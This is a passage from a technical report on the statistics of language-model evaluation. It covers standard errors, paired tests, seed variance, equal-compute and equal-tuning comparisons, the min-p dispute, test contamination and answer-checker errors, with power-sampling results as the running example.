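This is the standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing next to every score. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If many researchers each drew their own test and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

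For Karan and Du's power sampling results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the formula gives:

| Test set | Problems | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 74.8% | 1.9 points | 71% to 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 38.9% | 3.5 points | 32% to 46% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 57.3% | 3.9 points | 50% to 65% |

On GPQA Diamond, power sampling scored 3.6 points higher than low-temperature sampling. That difference is seven questions, about equal to the standard error of either score.

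AIME25 is far smaller, with only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues report 13.8% for power sampling and 9.6% for standard sampling, a difference of about one problem. They drew eight responses to each problem, so the counts are 33 and 23 correct out of 240. Even if all 240 responses were independent, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. This overstates the evidence, because eight responses to one problem provide much less information than responses to eight different problems.

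### Which problems, and which responses

A score can change because the test contained different problems or because the model happened to give different responses to the same ones. If a method gives K responses to each problem, the two sources contribute separately to the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

variance of the score = ( V_problems + V_responses / K ) / n

V_problems measures how much the chance of success varies from problem to problem. V_responses measures how much the result varies between responses to the same problem, averaged over the problems. More responses per problem shrink only the second term.

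In an example of Miller's, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_problems 1/12 and V_responses 1/6. For a test of 30 problems, the standard error is then:

| Responses per problem | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 5.8 points |
| 64 | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 5.3 points |

After ten responses there is little left to gain. The remaining 5.3 points come from having only 30 problems.

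Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the response term. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, a model at temperature 0 always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. V_responses falls to zero, but V_problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one ordinary response, but extra responses can no longer reduce it.

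Whether the choice of problems matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, analyzes evaluation results with explicit statistical models. According to a summary in Executive Gov, the report separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, only the responses are uncertain. A claim that a sampler improves *reasoning* is about the wider population, so the choice of those 30 AIME problems adds uncertainty too.

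### What happens when researchers repeat the runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the variation that comes from the responses. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500, changing only the random seed, which determines the responses a model gives. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, most widely on AIME24. They call this a standard deviation, but the standard deviation of accuracy on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if the responses are independent, so the upper figures are presumably the gap between the best and worst runs. Averages over ten runs were much steadier, and they recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

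They then re-ran a long list of published models on the same hardware and software, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500. These are some of the results, as the mean and standard deviation over runs:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2, trained from it by RL | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
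| DeepScaleR, trained from it by RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR, trained from it by RL | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |

The ± figures describe the variation between single runs. An average of ten runs varies less, by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On that basis, Open-RS2's lead on AIME24 is 0.9 standard errors, too small to be evidence of improvement, although the original Open-RS report claimed large gains. DeepScaleR's lead is 3.2 standard errors, and its lead on AIME25 is about the same size.

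Repeated runs on the same problems can't show whether a gain will carry over to new ones. LIMR's 10-point lead on AIME24 is more than six standard errors, so another ten runs on those problems would almost certainly confirm it, but the lead disappeared on the next year's 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to the older test, though with so few problems, some of it may also be luck in which ones the contest contained. The gain on MATH500, by contrast, is 12 points on 500 problems.

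Hardware and evaluation software also affect scores. The same model's score on AIME24 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even though each result was an average over seeds. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, a difference of four correct responses out of 90.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test 30 times. They tested ten reasoning strategies, such as voting and tree search, on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models with plain prompts. The six tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. The best model beat its closest rival in 88%.

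If run scores follow a bell curve, a 77% win rate means the two averages are about one run-to-run standard deviation apart. With 30 runs each, that gap is about four standard errors, so the ranking of the averages is fairly secure. Comparing just one run of each strategy would still give the wrong order nearly one time in four.

Potamitis and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment at temperatures 0, 0.35 and 0.7, with three strategies on three tasks. The middle half of the scores was about as widely spread at 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases wider. If random token choices caused most of the variation, it should have nearly vanished at 0. They didn't find the cause, but their candidates include how a provider's servers group requests and random steps in the strategies themselves. These models ran behind commercial interfaces, so a frozen model on one machine may well give steadier scores,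 but greedy decoding (temperature 0) doesn't guarantee a repeatable score.

### Comparing two methods on the same problems

So far each score has had its own margin of error. Most claims in this field are about a difference, such as power sampling's 74.8% on MATH500 against 69.0% for low temperature. If the two methods had faced separate sets of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be

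√(1.94² + 2.07²) = 2.84 points

and dividing 5.8 by 2.84 gives z = 2.0. The z-score is the difference measured in standard errors, and by convention a difference counts as statistically significant when z is above 1.96. With no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction 5% of the time.

This one only just qualifies. But both methods faced the *same* problems, and the calculation ignores that. Problems that both solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Only the problems on which they disagree matter. The totals are 374 and 345 correct, and one way to arrive at them is:

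| Illustrative counts | Low temperature right | Low temperature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power sampling right | 325 | 49 |
| Power sampling wrong | 20 | 106 |

The four counts are invented, because Karan and Du published only the totals. If the methods were equally good, each of the 69 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. The sign test compares the observed split with that expectation:

z = (49 − 20) / √(49 + 20) = 3.5

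Chance is a very poor explanation for a z of 3.5. But the same totals are consistent with other splits. If there had been only 29 disagreements, all in power sampling's favor, z would be 5.4. If the disagreements had split 155 to 126, the most the totals allow, z would be 1.7. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the headline scores, which is the best reason for papers to publish a file with one line per problem. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, makes the analysis easy by computing confidence intervals and paired tests from such a file.

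Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 408 MATH500 problems at least once in eight tries with standard sampling and 400 with power sampling. Treated as separate samples, these totals give z = 0.6. But the model solved ten problems only with standard sampling and two only with power sampling. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence, not visible in the totals alone, that power sampling narrowed the range of problems solved.

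When a paper gives only totals, a rule of thumb helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Applied to Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate z |
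|---|---|---|
| Power sampling over low temperature, MATH500 | 5.8 points | 3.0 |
| Power sampling over low temperature, HumanEval | 6.1 points | 1.6 |
| Power sampling over low temperature, GPQA Diamond | 3.6 points | 1.0 |
| GRPO over power sampling, MATH500 | 3.7 points | 1.9 |
| Power sampling over GRPO, HumanEval | 3.6 points | 0.9 |

Only the first is clear. The rule comes from comparisons between different models. Two samplers on one frozen model may agree more often, which would raise these values, but not enough to make very small gaps clear. The one-point difference between Scalable Power Sampling and Metropolis–Hastings on MATH500 has a z of about 0.5. Power sampling's 25-point lead over ordinary sampling is clearly real under any of these calculations.

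### How many problems a 3-point gain needs

A researcher can work backwards from the size of gain that matters. Miller's formula for the number of problems is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the gain and V is the variance of the difference between the two methods on one problem. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that really exists. Halving the gain quadruples the number of problems.

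For a 3-point gain at an accuracy of about 75%, the answer depends mostly on the design:

| Design | V | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems for each method, one response each | 0.375 | 3,270 |
| Same problems, one response each | 0.188 | 1,640 |
| Same problems, eight responses each | 0.056 | 490 |
| Same problems, unlimited responses | 0.038 | 330 |

The second row uses Wang's rule of thumb. The last two rows use a measurement from the same work, which drew about 1,000 responses per problem on MATH500. In its paired comparisons, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much standard error as the responses did, so it accounts for at most a fifth of the variance. With one response per problem, MATH500 is less than a third of the size needed and can reliably detect only gains of about 5.4 points or more. With eight responses per problem, it is just large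 enough.

Repeated runs help here, despite the earlier warning about seeds, because the scores are paired by problem. The same problems tend to be hard for two similar methods, so most of the luck in the choice of problems cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The remaining luck is mostly in the responses, and repetition reduces it. But repetition can take a lot of computation, since eight responses from a Metropolis–Hastings power sampler can take as much generation as 100 ordinary ones.

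In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, which is why he advises that new tests have at least 1,000. He assumes that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, which makes V equal to 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct value gives 727 questions. He also considers a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With the same correction, such a test can detect a difference of about 13 points with one response per question and about 7 points with ten. Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling on GPQA were 1.5 to 7 points with one response per question.

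Wang adds a warning that applies to most of the methods in this report. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time. With enough responses, the difference becomes highly statistically significant, yet a majority vote would bring both models close to 100%. A sharpening method can therefore produce a highly significant gain in pass@1 that is of little use to someone who already planned to take a majority vote.

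### Where the usual formulas fail

The 1.96 rule assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation only for large tests. If a model solves 3 of 30 problems, the rule gives an interval from an impossible −0.7% to 20.7%. If it solves none, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the model could never solve any such problem. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 0.0 ± 0.0 on AIME25 over ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

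Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how unreliable confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve, are on small benchmarks. They generated thousands of artificial test results from models with known accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

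They recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy under which the observed score would not be surprising. For 3 out of 30 it runs from 3.5% to 25.6%, and for 0 out of 30 from 0% to 11.4%. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For 0 out of 30 it runs from 0.1% to 11.2%, close to the Wilson interval. For a paired comparison with few disagreements, the exact coin-toss calculation does not rely on a bell-curve approximation, so it was the right choice for Zhang and colleagues, whose disagreements split ten to two.

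The bootstrap is more general and works for quantities that have no simple formula. To compare two methods on 120 problems, a researcher draws 120 problems at random from the test with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps both methods' results for each problem drawn and computes the difference between the methods, then repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the values. Drawing problems rather than individual responses matters because responses to the same problem are not independent evidence.

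Zhang and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws, and the intervals for shares of a gain are wide. RL-Replace recovered 90.5% of the reinforcement learning gain on AIME, with an interval from 77% to 109%. The share was 4.4 points higher on the 2024 and 2025 problems than on the 2022 and 2023 ones, but the interval for that difference runs from −32 to +41. A share divides one uncertain difference by another, so estimating it takes far more data than estimating either score.

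The bootstrap also can't add variety that the test results lack. If a model solved none of 30 problems, it also scores zero on every redrawn test. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like the standard ones, were too narrow on small tests. This is compatible with Miller's view that the bootstrap is unnecessary for simple averages over many questions. The standard formula and the bootstrap should nearly agree on MATH500, but neither is reliable on a single year of AIME.

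### Many comparisons at once

A table with three models and four test sets, like Karan and Du's, gives one method 12 chances to beat another. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 12 comparisons a difference needs a z of about 2.9 instead of 1.96. Power sampling's lead over low temperature on MATH500 would narrowly pass by Wang's rule of thumb. Zhang and colleagues' ten-against-two result would not pass if it were one of 12.

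The correction is strict, and it treats a table as a search for one lucky cell. Several modest differences in the same direction can also support one another. Wang suggests combining them by adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number. For power sampling over low temperature with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the values on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond give

(3.0 + 1.6 + 1.0) / √3 = 3.2

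That is good evidence that power sampling helps this model on these tests taken together, even though the GPQA result would be unremarkable by itself. This conclusion assumes a fair comparison, with comparable tuning and accurate grading for both methods. Standard errors don't measure whether the comparison was fair.

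## Equal compute, equal tuning and clean test data

A gap between two methods' scores can be too large to be due to chance and still come from an unfair comparison. One method may have generated ten times as much text as the other, been tuned over 30 settings while the other was run with only one, or gained more from test problems that were in the model's training data.

### What to hold equal

An experiment can hold at least five things equal:

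- attempts: how many responses each method may choose among
- generated tokens, including drafts that the method throws away
- model calls
- elapsed time
- the output limit, meaning how long a response may get before the software cuts it off

Methods that make the same number of model calls can generate very different numbers of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran two methods that each make seven model calls per question. On one test, the first generated 1,784 tokens and the second 1,197.

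The choice can reverse a ranking. Take Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, with an ordinary response as the unit of cost:

| | Metropolis–Hastings | Power-SMC | Vote among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 74.8 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Generated tokens | 9 to 14 | about 64 | about 16 |
| Elapsed time | 18.2 | 1.5 | not reported |

A user who pays by the token would prefer Metropolis–Hastings to Power-SMC, but one who wants a fast answer would much prefer Power-SMC. Azizi and colleagues measured the times, and the vote comes from Ji and colleagues. The 16 responses are independent, so a machine with spare capacity can generate them all at once.

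Mirzaei counts generated tokens instead of measuring time, because time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work can run in parallel. That count leaves out the text a model reads. When a model picks the best of its own eight solutions, it reads all eight again, and counting that text as well made the method look worse in every comparison Mirzaei recalculated.

The output limit gets less attention, but it can change a result completely. Arzhantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with three limits:

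| Test set | Limit | One ordinary response | Vote among 32 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2,048 | 20.7 | 39.0 | 48.2 |
| | 4,096 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| | 8,192 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MATH500 | 2,048 | 29.2 | 54.2 | 29.2 |
| | 4,096 | 45.1 | 70.8 | 44.3 |
| | 8,192 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 64.8 or 69.4 |

The two tables disagree about the last score. On HumanEval+, power sampling gained 27.5 points at the shortest limit and 4.7 at the longest. At 2,048 tokens, this model probably reaches the limit before finishing most problems, so a method that tends to finish sooner scores higher for that reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because power sampling gained nothing on MATH500 at any limit. But a reader who saw only the first row would get a very different idea of the method.

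### Power sampling against a vote

Karan and Du call their sampler single-shot because it returns one response. They estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, enough for about nine ordinary responses (or 14 by the fuller count). An equal-compute comparison would therefore test the sampler against a vote or Best-of-N on nine to 14 ordinary responses, but their paper doesn't include one.

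Ji and colleagues come close. They report a vote among 16 responses and a Best-of-32 that returns the response with the highest likelihood:

| Test set | Model | Best-of-32 | Vote among 16 | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 78.9 | 74.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 42.0 | 46.2 | 42.4 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
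| | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 74.2 | 62.2 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 43.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.3 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

The vote, which has a slightly larger compute budget, wins four comparisons, loses four and ties one. Its losses on GPQA are by one to seven questions. On this evidence, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler performs about as well as a vote with a similar compute budget, but is much slower. Ji and colleagues' own sampler beat the vote in most of these comparisons, but it can generate 64 rollouts for each block of text, and they don't report its total token count.

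Azizi and colleagues instead matched the number of attempts, giving Best-of-N 64 responses and Power-SMC 64 candidates. Power-SMC scored 1 to 12 points higher in all six comparisons. But their Best-of-64 is a weak baseline because it picks the response with the highest total likelihood, which favors short responses, and they don't report a vote among the 64. Ji and colleagues' vote used a quarter as many responses as Power-SMC and scored higher on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it scored 4.5 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B.

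Arzhantsev and colleagues compared power sampling with a vote among 32 responses, which uses compute of the same order. With the usual 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, power sampling takes about 43 times as much compute as ordinary sampling for a response that fills the length limit, and about 23 times as much for one half that long. The vote won easily on MATH500 with both models they could test. On code, the two methods were within about 4 points of each other, which fits the difficulty of voting on programs. The researchers couldn't test power sampling on Qwen3-8B because it took more than four hours per prompt.

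The most closely matched comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who used the same eight responses for both methods. Power weights did worse than an equal vote in seven of nine settings.

Other methods that use extra compute also have trouble beating this baseline. Mirzaei tested seven prompting methods, such as asking a model to criticize and rewrite its answer, on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei sampled 16 ordinary responses to each question, used them to plot the accuracy of a vote against the number of tokens it used, and compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of the smallest model scored 74.0%, compared with 70.1% for a single response. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per question, and a vote using that many tokens scored 79.2%.

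In 36 such comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Two of those ten differences remain reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each comparison used only 150 questions, so gains of a few points could have been missed. Mirzaei also had the models choose the best of eight responses, and compared this with taking the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models and 1 to 2 points higher, within the margin of error, for the largest.

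*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar result for PSV, a more elaborate method that selects among varied candidates using validation problems and then takes a vote. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH500, a plain vote at a tuned temperature scored 77.7%, against 74.7% for PSV at the same budget. The plain vote did worse with weaker base models, where correct answers were too rare to win the vote.

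The RL model should also get as much compute as power sampling. Karan and Du's GRPO score is for one ordinary response, but the compute used for power sampling would also allow a vote among several of the RL model's responses. It is unclear how much this would improve its score. When Ji and colleagues tested the RL version of DeepSeekMath on MATH500, a vote among 16 responses scored 49.2%, the same as one response.

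### Tuning as a hidden advantage

Every sampler has settings, and people who propose a new sampler usually try several. Suppose that 30 settings all have the same true accuracy on MATH500, and that random variation in the responses gives each measured score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the 30 scores will be about 3.1 points too high on average, and the highest of six about 1.9. A baseline measured with a single setting does not have this upward bias.

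Karan and Du compared values of α on MATH500 itself and kept the best one, while leaving the low-temperature baseline at 0.25. Their accuracy hardly changed once α reached 2, so tuning on the test set probably helped them little. Such tuning matters more when the difference between samplers is small, as with Power-SMC's 1.3-point lead over Metropolis–Hastings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Azizi and colleagues tried five schedules for raising α on the same model and test set. Scores ranged from 74.0% with no gradual increase, which would erase the lead, to 76.2% with the schedule they adopted. They used the same schedule on other models and test sets, so this concern is weaker there.

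In another example, Yang and colleagues tested one model on the code benchmark BigCodeBench and searched for SoftSat's best reweighting strength at each batch size. They report that SoftSat with the best strength beat the equal vote at every size. But SoftSat turns into the equal vote as its strength approaches zero, so the best of several strengths was very unlikely to do worse.

Researchers can make comparisons fairer by choosing each method's settings on problems that are not in the test set. They can also try the same number of settings for every method, as critics did when they tested a sampler called min-p.

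### The min-p dispute

Min-p, a relative of top-p, discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1, a top token at 0.50 sets the cutoff at 0.05, and a top token at 0.05 sets it at 0.005, so the sampler allows more variety when probability is spread across many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and claimed better quality and diversity than other samplers, especially at high temperatures, and higher scores on GSM8K and GPQA. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper, its 18th highest-scoring submission, for a talk in 2025.

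*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examines the evidence and includes a large sweep on GSM8K. The sweep covered nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 families, in base and instruction-tuned versions. It used 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six values each for top-k, top-p and min-p, giving 186 settings for each of these samplers and 31 for plain temperature sampling, all with three random seeds. The sweep and a later rerun took about 6,000 A100 GPU-hours.

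They then gave each sampler the same amount of tuning. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged that score over 150 repetitions. Min-p matched the other samplers or did worse. Many models scored highest at low temperatures whichever sampler they used, and at those temperatures the choice of cutoff has little effect.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, though Schaeffer and colleagues had copied the command from a notebook Nguyen's group had made public. The rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same result, except that min-p now came out ahead for two of 12 models. GSM8K is only one test, and Schaeffer and colleagues want more research before anyone concludes that all samplers are equally good once tuned. But the GSM8K results contradict the claim that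 min-p is superior across benchmarks and temperatures.

The human evaluation had different problems. Participants rated the quality and diversity of stories generated at temperatures 1, 2 and 3, with a looser and a stricter cutoff. The paper described the study as a comparison of min-p with top-p and left out the participants' scores for plain temperature sampling, which made up a third of the total. It used a single test on pooled data to support its claim that min-p "consistently" scored higher. The pooled data included a top-p setting of 0.1, which often leaves only one token to choose from.

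Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the looser setting, where min-p should have done best. Min-p was significantly ahead in five of them, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also read the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain temperature sampling than preferred min-p.

The only source used here for the original authors' reply is the critics' account. Nguyen and colleagues called the stricter setting "quite experimental", added the missing scores to the final version, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also ran a second human evaluation, with a complete story instead of three short paragraphs, more reading time, a new scoring guide and top-p settings of 0.9 and 0.95. They applied temperature before the cutoff in this evaluation. In the first, they had applied it afterwards, so it could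 only change the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

In the new data, min-p beat the other samplers in some conditions, such as the looser setting at temperature 2, but it scored lower there than at temperature 1. This supports the narrower claim that min-p reduces the loss in quality at high temperatures. It gives no reason to switch to min-p if a user can lower the temperature instead. The original paper's comparison by a judge model also had a tuning problem, because it tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling.

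### Baselines that are easy to beat

Power sampling's largest gains are over ordinary sampling at temperature 1, which few people would use for mathematics. Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute and produces most of the gain on MATH500. The score for ordinary sampling also varies between studies. Karan and Du report 49.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues, using their own prompt and settings, measured 64.3%.

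The code results are worse in this respect. Karan and Du highlight a gain of 51.9 points on HumanEval for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, from 21.3% to 73.2%. Azizi and colleagues measured a baseline of 51.8% for the same model. Metropolis–Hastings raised it by only 11 points, to 62.8%, while low temperature reached 65.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, Ji and colleagues' vote appears to raise HumanEval from 32.9% to 74.2%. Programs rarely match closely enough for a vote to help that much. It is more likely that the 32.9% baseline is too low, since Azizi and colleagues measured about twice that.

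Later papers don't offer much independent confirmation, because they share baselines. Ji and colleagues' ordinary, low-temperature and GRPO scores for the two Qwen models match Karan and Du's to the last digit. Azizi and colleagues took their GRPO models from Karan and Du. An error in the original numbers would therefore appear in all three papers.

The RL models vary in quality. Karan and Du trained theirs with the GRPO code from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), using its default settings for the Qwen models. For Phi, they looked for settings that kept training stable, but the trained model barely beat its starting model on MATH500 and scored below it on HumanEval. Their largest reported margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points, is over this Phi model and reflects a training run that went badly.

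Ji and colleagues compare samplers on the DeepSeekMath base model with the public RL version, which DeepSeek had instruction-tuned before reinforcement learning. The RL version's 2.8-point lead over their sampler on MATH500 therefore reflects both stages of training. Zhang and colleagues trained their own RL models directly from the base models they sampled and found gaps of about 10 points.

### Test problems in the training data

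The MATH problems and their solutions have been public since 2021, and pretraining data includes a large part of the public web. A model trained on a test problem may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data contamination.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models had memorized MATH500 in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by giving them only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none of the questions word for word. This pattern is hard to explain without memorization, and many of the best power-sampling results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

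Contamination can distort a comparison between two samplers even when they share one frozen model, because sharpening favors memorized text. Suppose a model has memorized a 300-token solution and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.99. Ordinary sampling produces that solution about 5% of the time. A fresh solution of the same length, at 0.9 per token, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sampling from the power distribution at α = 4 would return the memorized solution practically every time, while that solution would have little effect on a vote among ordinary responses. A sampler could therefore gain a lot on old problems and nothing on new ones. This is an argument about the mechanism, and measuring the size of the effect would take a comparison on matched old and new problems.

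Results on newer problems are only suggestive. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored less than half as much on AIME25, held after the model's release, as on AIME24, held before it. Thirty problems a year is too few to rule out that the 2025 contest was harder. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling on either year's problems, but AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH500, which could also explain that result. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are also recent, Arzhantsev and colleagues measured gains of 0.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B over ordinary sampling.

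Results from other model families are some evidence that memorization in Qwen doesn't fully explain the gains. In Ji and colleagues' table, Metropolis–Hastings beat low temperature on MATH500 by 5.8 points for both DeepSeekMath-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model gained 3.5 points over standard sampling. The non-Qwen models may have seen some of the problems too, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test found little sign of this in a Llama model of the same generation.

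## How answer checkers and model judges distort gains

Every score so far came from a program or a model that marked responses as correct or incorrect. These graders make mistakes, which can shrink a real gain or create a false one. If a grader treats two methods' responses differently, the comparison can be wrong even when the methods have equal compute, equal tuning and clean test problems.

### From a response to a verdict

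Prompts for mathematics problems usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, so that a program can find it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, gives a typical procedure:

1. Extract the answer that follows the reasoning.
2. Parse it with Math-Verify, an open-source library that converts mathematical text into a standard form.
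3. Accept it if the result matches the reference answer character for character.
4. Otherwise, put the reference answer in a box too, and let Math-Verify test whether the two expressions are equal.

The box in step 4 matters because parsing a bare reference answer can change the expression. The equality test is symbolic, so it can recognize that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same, for example by simplifying their difference to zero. But *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that some equivalences depend on the question. An answer of 0.33 is right if the question asks for two decimal places and wrong if it asks for an exact fraction. *AutoVerifier*'s checker outperformed earlier ones but averaged only 93% accuracy across four benchmarks.

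For multiple-choice questions, the parser looks for a letter. For code, the grader has to extract the program from any surrounding text before running the unit tests.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a set of harder problems. A fixed checker can also understate progress, because the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which tend to solve problems with more complicated answers.

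*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The most common cause was a difference in language, where the response or the reference answer contained words as well as symbols.

Much simpler differences can also cause a rejection. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and checked whether four checker configurations still accepted them:

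| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text-cleaning rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Three-stage check (text, number, symbols) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half the rewrites. With the default setting, 93% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation, such as a period after the answer. The three-stage checker failed on the rewrites only by crashing or otherwise returning no verdict. But it also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. This bug doesn't affect AIME answers, which never exceed 999. Real responses don't contain these variations as often as Xin's test did, so the percentages aren't error rates for any benchmark. The test does show that a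 score can depend on a checker setting that papers seldom report.

Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass@k by as much as 28.9%. Karan and Du used the original HumanEval tests, so some programs they counted as correct probably have bugs.

### Gains from finishing and formatting

A response scores only if it contains an answer that the grader can read. The score is therefore the share of responses with a readable answer multiplied by the accuracy among those responses. Suppose a baseline gives a readable answer 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, for a score of 49%. A new sampler raises the readable share to 95% and the accuracy to 72%, for a score of 68.4%. If accuracy had stayed at 70%, the score would have been 66.5%, so the increase in readable answers accounts for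 17.5 of the 19.4 points gained.

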